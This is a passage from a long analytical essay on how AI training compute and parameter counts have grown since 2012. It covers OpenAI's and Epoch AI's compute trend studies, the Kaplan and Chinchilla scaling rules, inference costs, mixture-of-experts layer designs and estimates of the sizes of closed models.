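Where a paper gave too little detail to count operations, "AI and Compute" multiplied the number of GPUs by their top speed and the training time, then assumed that the GPUs ran at a third of that speed on average. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second each, which gives 0.0058 petaFLOPS-days. Counting operations gives 0.0054. The two methods agreed less well for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks to find the best design.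 Counting operations gave 22 petaFLOPS-days, and the estimate from GPU time gave 31.

The figure for Google's 2016 translation system was partly a guess. Amodei and Hernandez knew how long the research version had trained, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times. That meant it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute, and they used the geometric mean, about 32.

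The compute estimates in "AI and Compute" were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size barely change the doubling time because the total rise is 300,000-fold. If AlphaGo Zero used three times as much compute as estimated, the doubling time between the first and last system would be 3.1 months, and if it used a third as much, 3.7 months. The choice of AlphaGo Zero as the end point affects the doubling time much more than these errors do.

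Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Neural Architecture Search ran on 400 times as many GPUs as AlexNet, each 2.7 times as fast, for five times as long, which together is about 5,400 times the compute. Until 2014, most of the systems used one to eight GPUs because few researchers had the means to train on more. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years. They believed the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

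In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten papers, extending the data back to the perceptron of 1959. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The estimates for these older systems are accurate only to within an order of magnitude, but compute rose by about eight orders of magnitude over the period, so the slower rate is fairly secure. The "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, are barely visible in the data. The data exclude expert systems, which attracted a lot of the investment at the time but followed hand-written rules and needed no training.

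The growth of training compute sped up around 2012, when the doubling time became about seven times shorter. Network sizes showed no similar change until 2018.

### Garfinkel's objection

OpenAI presented its trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. Ben Garfinkel, in a guest post for AI Impacts, replied that the same data could support the opposite conclusion, because if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each increase produced.

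Someone who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would have attributed the progress since 2012 to a sevenfold rise in compute, or 2.8 doublings. If compute had really doubled 18 times, each doubling had produced only about a sixth as much progress as they thought. Such rapid growth would also be harder to sustain, as Carey had argued. Garfinkel concluded that, unless something major changed, progress should slow down fairly soon and leave AI less advanced than people expected.

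He pointed out that people in other fields usually treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry about "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that research spending has grown exponentially while the development of new drugs has not sped up.

Garfinkel saw one way to argue for the optimistic reading. If a certain amount of compute is enough to match the human brain, faster growth means reaching that amount sooner. But anyone making this argument would have to estimate the amount independently, and give reasons to think that compute will reach it before the trend ends and that little besides compute is missing. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. He also noted that OpenAI's data cover only the best-funded projects, so they are a poor guide to progress if it depends on what a typical talented researcher can use.

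Garfinkel's point about returns is correct, and it applies to any discovery that an input has grown faster than people thought. Growth in compute did slow, but the slowdown in progress that he expected has not happened. Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into an index of capability. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Reasoning models are arguably the kind of major change for which he made an exception.

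### Did growth stall after AlphaGo Zero?

Alex Lyzhov (2021) argued that the trend reported in *AI and Compute*, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, had ended around the time OpenAI published it in 2018. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, he added seven newer models to the data and found that GPT-3, the largest by compute in 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That implies a doubling time of more than two years. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two models.

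This comparison exaggerates the slowdown because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend. Lohn and Musser's trend line, extended back to October 2017, gives about 36 petaFLOPS-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times as much. Even without a slowdown, the trend would not have reached AlphaGo Zero's level until the spring of 2019. GPT-3 fell below the line by a factor of between five and six, so growth had slowed but not stopped.

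### Three eras, and a rerun of OpenAI's period

*Compute Trends* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, separated 123 systems into three groups. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Group | Systems | Doubling time in months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

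The large-scale group begins with AlphaGo and includes GPT-3. To define it, Sevilla and colleagues compared the logarithm of each system's compute with the average for systems from about the same time. A system counted as large-scale if it was more than 0.76 standard deviations above that average. They had first picked the group by eye and then chosen a threshold that reproduced it, which sounds circular, but the exact threshold makes little difference. Lowering it to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 systems to 32 and lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. (The number of systems varies a little between their tables.)

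To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, they analyzed OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, separately from the years that followed.

| Period | All systems | Ordinary | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Both periods together | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months |

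For the years OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is well within that range, so the two studies agree about those years, even though the newer data contained 31 systems instead of 15. Sevilla and colleagues reported slower growth than OpenAI because they continued to 2022 and treated the largest systems separately, and either choice alone would have produced a slower rate.

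In the first column, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half. This is possible because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the second starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. DeepMind's huge Go programs came at the end of the first period and pull up the end of its line, while most of the systems that followed were much smaller. Splitting the data at such a peak makes growth look faster on both sides, so a doubling time of 5.7 months describes the decade better than 3.7 or 4.5.

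The other two columns show that growth slowed among large-scale systems. Their doubling time rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, while the training compute of ordinary systems kept doubling every four to five months. The ranges for the two large-scale estimates don't overlap (2.1 to 3.5 months before, and 5.4 to 14.6 after), but the earlier estimate is based on only seven systems, several of them versions of AlphaGo.

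Sevilla and colleagues preferred to describe the data as two separate trends, because companies had suddenly become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects. They acknowledged that it could also be described as a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. Under either description, OpenAI's growth rate was accurate for the period it covered but predicted later growth poorly.

### The frontier since 2018

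By 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in *Compute Trends*. The training compute of notable models as a whole had kept growing at about its earlier rate. It grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 (90% range 3.7 to 4.6), which is a doubling every 5.9 months.

Epoch AI also defined a frontier model more simply, as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Over the whole period, frontier compute grew 5.3-fold a year. But a line whose slope could change fitted much better than a straight one, with the change estimated at around January 2018 (range October 2016 to August 2019). After that, frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year (90% range 3.6 to 4.9).

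The next table compares the shapes Epoch AI tried. Each figure is the shape's Bayesian information criterion minus that of a single exponential, so a negative number means a better score than the single exponential. "Jump" means the line could also move up or down at the break.

| Models | Change of slope | Jump and change of slope | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 |
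| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 |
| All notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 |
| Top ten language models since June 2017 | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 |

For notable models as a whole, a single exponential fits best. For the two groups of leading models, a trend with a break fits best by 15 to 21 points, which is strong evidence, and growth was slower after the break in both groups. Hyperbolic growth, which Turchin found in human history, isn't the best fit for any group and fits frontier compute very badly. For notable models as a whole, its fit is close enough that Epoch AI didn't rule out some acceleration. Over a longer span, compute clearly accelerated, because it grew much more slowly before 2010.

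The size of the slowdown depends on whether the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. The number of models counted as the frontier matters much less, since any choice between the top 5 and the top 20 gives an average rate of 5.2- to 5.4-fold a year for the whole period.

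Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers before 2018 had far more computing power available than they were using. Once they saw that larger training runs were worthwhile, they could scale up quickly by combining existing GPUs, but past about 10²² FLOP they needed large, specially built clusters. The data on Neural Architecture Search make this plausible, since its 800 GPUs, running at a third of their top speed, would have taken about 104 days to reach 10²² FLOP. A team could go from two GPUs to 800 with hardware already on sale, but had to build data centres to reach 100,000.

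*Compute Trends* lists other possible causes. One is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, but it came too late to explain a slowdown around 2018. Another is that companies had reached the limits of their budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of millions of dollars they later spent on single runs. A third is the difficulty of splitting a model across many machines, which fits well with Epoch AI's account. Some companies may also have trained larger models in secret.

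GPT-4's training compute is a rough test of the different growth rates. The table projects compute at each rate from GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Growth rate | Factor per year | Projected compute | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 times |
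| Frontier models after 2018 | 4.2 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 times |
| Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling | 11.5 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 14 times |

The second row comes closest, but it has an advantage because Epoch AI fitted that rate to data that included GPT-4. The first and third rows use only what was known in mid-2020, and they miss by a factor of about three in opposite directions. A forecaster in 2020 would have done reasonably well with any long-run average, but badly with the rate from OpenAI's five-year period.

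### The largest runs to late 2026

According to Epoch AI, training compute for the top five frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest amount used to train any single language model has grown somewhat more slowly. It rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, released in July 2025, or 4.2-fold a year.

The compute used in the largest known training run has hardly grown since early 2025. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used only slightly more, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. If the record had grown fivefold a year from Grok-3, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by that date.

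This could be a second slowdown, or the larger runs could be secret. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only nine had what Epoch called high-precision estimates, based mostly on known sizes, datasets or hardware. Eight had no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For some of the other models whose developers haven't disclosed training compute, Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known, and used the curve to estimate the compute behind the undisclosed model's score. It then took the median of these estimates. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of five. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which improve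 their scores by using extra compute when they answer, so it is least useful for the newest systems.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by more than a factor of three. The estimate based on benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. The other comes from the ranges for the number of chips and days behind Epoch AI's cost estimate. Taking the geometric means of those ranges, and assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

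### Why GPT-5 probably used less

OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Another 100-fold increase from GPT-4 would have brought GPT-5 to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

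The argument depends on the two main stages of training: pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and post-training, in which developers refine how it reasons and responds. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, they allowed a developer to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train might now cost only $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train.

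OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because applying them would have required many slow experiments and much more high-quality training data while competitors were releasing better coding models. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

If this is right, the pause should be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing by as much as tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training spending in the example above would match the cost of pretraining after four months and reach $200 million after eight. After that, it could keep growing only if the whole budget grew. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but the largest run in Epoch AI's data is still Grok 4's,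 so there is no published estimate to test this prediction against.

The largest training runs also no longer reliably produce the best models. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have led to more than 50 times. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

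OpenAI's total use of compute didn't shrink either. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. More of that money seems to have gone into experiments, which the usual estimates of training compute leave out. It isn't always clear what those estimates should include. For example, if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, one could reasonably add the large model's training compute to the smaller model's total.

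### Why compute slowed as parameters sped up

Around 2018, growth in frontier compute slowed while growth in model size jumped. Part of the contrast arises because the compute figures describe the ten largest models, while Villalobos and colleagues' parameter figures describe notable models of all sizes. But a contrast remains when both figures describe notable models. Their compute grew about fourfold a year both before and after 2018, while growth in their size rose from at most 60% a year to sevenfold.

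Villalobos and colleagues suggested that research had moved to language, where models have many parameters relative to the compute they use. Lohn and Musser describe such a move among the largest models, from images to games in the mid-2010s and then to language after the transformer was invented. Dividing training compute by the number of parameters is one way to test the idea.

| System | Task | Year | Parameters | Training FLOP per parameter |
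|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 2012 | 60 million | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Google's dense translation system | Language | 2016 | 278 million | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| AlphaZero | Games | 2017 | Fewer than AlexNet | About 10¹⁵ |
| GPT-3 | Language | 2020 | 175 billion | 1.8 × 10¹² |

The explanation fits the largest training runs well. AlphaZero used roughly 500 times as much compute per parameter as GPT-3, so when language models replaced game-playing programs as the largest projects, networks could become far larger with only slightly more compute.

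This explanation works less well for notable models in general, because few of them played games. Of the 93 systems since 2009 that *Compute Trends* sorts by field, 13 played games, 36 worked with language and 25 worked with images. Moving from images to language wouldn't obviously have the same effect, since AlexNet used far less compute per parameter than GPT-3.

A move to language also can't explain why language models themselves suddenly grew faster, and most of the jump in size occurred among them. Google's translation system used about 14 times as much compute per parameter as GPT-3. The estimate of the translation system's compute relies on a guess, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 43, but even a ratio of 4 means that developers working on language began to put much more of their compute into making networks larger.

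Language models could grow in both size and training compute for a while because they started well below the frontier. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, more than twice as fast as that of notable models in general. Growth among the ten largest language models then slowed to fivefold a year around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 caught up with the biggest systems in other fields.

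The slowdown in frontier compute probably had a separate cause. It still appears when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, and a change of research topic gives companies no reason to spend less on computing. The limits of existing clusters explain the slowdown better. Language models had not yet reached those limits, so they could keep growing quickly for another two years.

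## Whether more compute still means more parameters

From 2020 to 2022, language model developers used most of their extra compute to make models bigger, as the best available research recommended. That advice turned out to be wrong, and the cost of answering users' questions soon gave developers another reason to keep models small. The largest models have been growing again since 2025, but mostly by adding parameters that are used for only some tokens.

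### Two rules for spending compute

Kaplan and colleagues measured a language model's error by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. As long as data and compute don't run short, loss falls as a power of the number of parameters:

loss ∝ 1 / N^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many. More data and more compute lower the loss in a similar way.

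Training compute C is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model can process fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion, and concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73, which means D grows only as C^0.27.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked the same question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They answered it in three ways:

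- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and, for every compute budget, picked the run with the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss then forms a valley, because small models have too few parameters and large ones see too little text. The best size is at the bottom.
- They fitted a formula to all the runs, in which E is the part of the loss that no model could remove:

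loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

With C fixed, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. At the best size, these two changes have equal and opposite effects on the loss, so αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. The best N therefore grows as C^(β / (α + β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. The table compares the two rules, using an exponent of 0.50 for the second.

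| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, if compute rises 100-fold | 29 times | 10 times |
| Training tokens, if compute rises 100-fold | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| Yearly growth in size, if compute grows fivefold a year | 3.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Doubling time for size at that rate | 7 months | 10 months |

Under either rule, if compute grows exponentially, model size does too, but at a slower rate. Neither rule gives a reason to expect size to grow faster than exponentially unless compute does.

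### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also beat Megatron-Turing, which had 530 billion parameters, on a wide range of tasks. On one test of factual questions answered from memory, Chinchilla got 31.5% right and Gopher 24.5%. Gopher had four times as many parameters for storing facts, but it had probably been trained on too little text to make full use of them.

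The comparison is imperfect. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm, and because it trained on over four times as much text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test questions. But the gains appeared on so many tests that these differences are unlikely to account for all of them.

Most other large models of the time were, like Gopher, too large for the compute used to train them. Between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing, the largest dense models tripled in size while their training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model of about Megatron-Turing's size is the best choice only with about 40 times as much compute as it had. GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with about 50 billion parameters, in the middle of the parameter gap that Villalobos and colleagues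 tried to explain. So part of the jump in model size around 2020 came from developers following a mistaken rule.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so that the parameters settle by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the parameters had not yet settled. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, so runs of about the full length seemed best at every compute budget. That left model size as the main thing to increase.

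Two later studies found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. When they left out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had, they got an exponent close to 0.73. By their formula, embeddings make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and their share shrinks as models grow. A count without embeddings therefore rises faster than the full count. On this account, Kaplan's rule described small models fairly well but did not hold for large ones.

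*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes another problem, which comes from the warm-up at the start of training, when developers raise the learning rate slowly from zero. In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the warm-up took 1.6 billion tokens (3,000 steps of 524,288 tokens). At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its ideal run would have ended an eighth of the way through the warm-up. The smallest budgets therefore seemed to require smaller models and longer runs than they did, and the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

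Both studies reproduced Chinchilla's exponent without ever lowering the learning rate. This is evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, but not against their rule.

The rule is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fitted formula, cites a study in which better training text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, so even their rule may recommend models that are too large.

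### The cost of answering

Chinchilla's rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with six in training. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has taken about as much compute as training it.

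Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have put the same compute into a model with 77 billion parameters. If users put 10 trillion tokens through each model, training and use together would take 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP for the small model and 2.3 × 10²⁴ for the large one. The large model should predict text somewhat better, but each answer would take nearly ten times as much compute.

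By the end of 2024 this had affected the leading models too. Erdil estimated in December that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. None of these figures is official. GPT-4 was the first model whose size OpenAI kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

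Erdil inferred the sizes from speed and price. To generate each token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory, so a smaller model can run faster and more cheaply. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, reached at most about 55. Erdil then calculated how fast and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

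He thought this figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because its speed and price might also fit a model as large as GPT-4 if Anthropic made no profit on it. Better evidence that models had shrunk came from open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download them. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) outperformed the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

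Erdil gave several reasons for the shrinkage besides the move to Chinchilla's rule. Demand had surged after ChatGPT, which made cheap answers more valuable. Developers had learned to train small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. Reasoning models might generate ten hidden tokens for every one they show the user, so speed mattered more. Developers could also now use training compute to generate better text to train on, instead of using it to train a larger model.

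Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, partly because developers could switch to Chinchilla's rule only once. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. He also estimated that a model with about 100 trillion parameters, the size Turchin had predicted for 2024, would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to run on existing chips. That was 300 times the price of GPT-4o, and the model would write only 10 to 20 tokens a second. He thought most customers would get better value from models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

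### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

To add parameters without making each answer much more expensive, developers now use more elaborate versions of the mixture-of-experts design behind Google's 137-billion-parameter network of 2017. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a recent example. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the relevant part of its layers, where a list of 7,168 numbers represents each token:

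1. The router, the counterpart of the gate in Google's network, calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each of 896 experts.
2. It adds a correction to each score and selects the 16 experts with the highest totals.
3. It then sets the corrections aside and rescales the 16 original scores so that they add up to 1. These are the experts' weights.
4. The layer compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and each selected expert transforms them through a middle layer of 3,072 neurons.
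5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, adds up the results and expands them to 7,168 numbers again.
6. Two more experts, which process every token, work on the uncompressed numbers, and the layer adds their output to the rest.

The corrections in step 2 spread tokens evenly across the experts. Without them, a few experts can receive most of the tokens while others learn almost nothing. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes how this happened to Trinity, a model from the American start-up Arcee AI. Some of its 256 experts stopped receiving tokens, and the model stopped improving. The corrections were adjusted by the same amount however uneven the load was, so they kept overshooting. Arcee made each adjustment proportional to the imbalance, which solved the problem together with five other changes. An expert that receives no tokens still counts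 towards a model's size, so a high parameter count doesn't guarantee high capacity.

Each selectable expert in Kimi K3 has three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or 33 million parameters. The 896 in each layer have 29.6 billion parameters in total, and the 16 that process a given token have 0.53 billion. Across K3's 93 layers, the experts have about 2.75 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's published 2.8 trillion.

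### Total and active parameters

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact counts for a smaller model, which has 31.75 billion parameters, 29.83 billion in experts and 1.92 billion elsewhere. For each token, the model uses 1.84 billion of the expert parameters and all of the others, or 3.75 billion in total. Nvidia's convention leaves out the input embeddings, which lowers the active count to 3.31 billion, so published active counts for the same model can differ by more than a tenth.

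Developers can increase a model's total parameters without increasing the number used per token. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but both models use 33 billion parameters per token. Based on the dimensions in the report, the extra experts add roughly 170 billion parameters to the total.

The next table compares GPT-3 with seven open-weight models. The figures for Kimi K2 come from a survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), and those for Kimi K3 from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Mistral AI published the sizes of its models in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), *Mistral Small 4* and *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

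| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 2026 | About 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2026 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% |
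| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but 40% fewer active parameters. Mistral's models have changed in the same way. Mistral Large 2, a dense model from 2024, used all of its 123 billion parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4 has more than eight times as many parameters as Large 2 but uses fewer than half as many per token. Even Mistral Small 4 has nearly as many total parameters as Large 2.

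Kimi K3 also raised the published parameter record for language models. Excluding *M6-10T*, the Switch Transformer had held that record since 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, so the record grew by about 11% a year. Other Chinese models had matched the old record by the time K3 appeared. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 trillion each, and mentions a 2.7-trillion-parameter model in development at MiniMax.

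Active parameters are the right count for estimating training compute, but total parameters better predict how much factual knowledge a model has. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores on Li's test of obscure facts, and active size explained 41%.

### The sizes of closed models

Developers of closed models usually keep parameter counts secret, but Alibaba said in September 2025 that its Qwen3-Max-Preview had over a trillion parameters, according to ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters*. The same article puts GPT-4.5 at 5 to 7 trillion but gives no source, so that figure is only a rumour.

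Elon Musk has been more open about xAI's models, but his figures don't show a clear trend. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would put those two at 3 trillion each. In July 2026, however, Musk described a new 2-trillion-parameter model as an improvement on the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5. His statement is reproduced in a vendor's blog post, BASENOR's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* gives 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. If all these figures are correct, xAI's models became smaller after Grok 4.

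For other closed models, there are only estimates of size. Li, for example, estimates size from factual recall, using a line on which each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The table gives some results from the revised version of his study.

| Model | Estimated total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
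| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.6 trillion | 0.2 to 1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 trillion | 0.1 to 0.8 trillion |

Two of these estimates can be compared with developers' own statements. Musk's figure for Grok 4 is 1.5 times Li's, and Alibaba's figure for Qwen3 Max is at least 1.7 times Li's. Both fall within the ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

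The ranges also don't cover every source of error. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is less than a fifth of the one for Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to the newer model being more willing to say that it doesn't know. A refusal earns no points, so the estimates for cautious models are lower bounds. Other kinds of training can make the estimate too high. One 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored like a model with 490 billion.

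The estimates also depend on Li's scoring method. The first version of the study deducted points for wrong answers and estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, according to Alan D. Thompson, who tracks model sizes on his website. The estimate halved in the revision, which dropped the penalty and changed the set of models used to fit the line. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. Adding Kimi K3 would extend the line to 2.8 trillion parameters, so the highest estimates would require less extrapolation.

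Recall and price give different estimates of how much OpenAI's models shrank after GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of Li's questions and GPT-4o 65.4%, which on his line corresponds to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. That is a 1.6-fold reduction, whereas Erdil's method gave a reduction of about eightfold. Both could be partly right, because price and speed mostly reflect active parameters, while recall reflects total parameters. GPT-4o may use a smaller share of its parameters for each token. It may also have trained on more text and used more of its capacity to store facts, as Chinchilla did compared with Gopher.

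The highest current figures are speculation. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters. The estimate is based on how large a model Anthropic could serve with the memory of the Google chips it probably uses, so it doesn't show how large a model Anthropic built.

### Does size still track capability?

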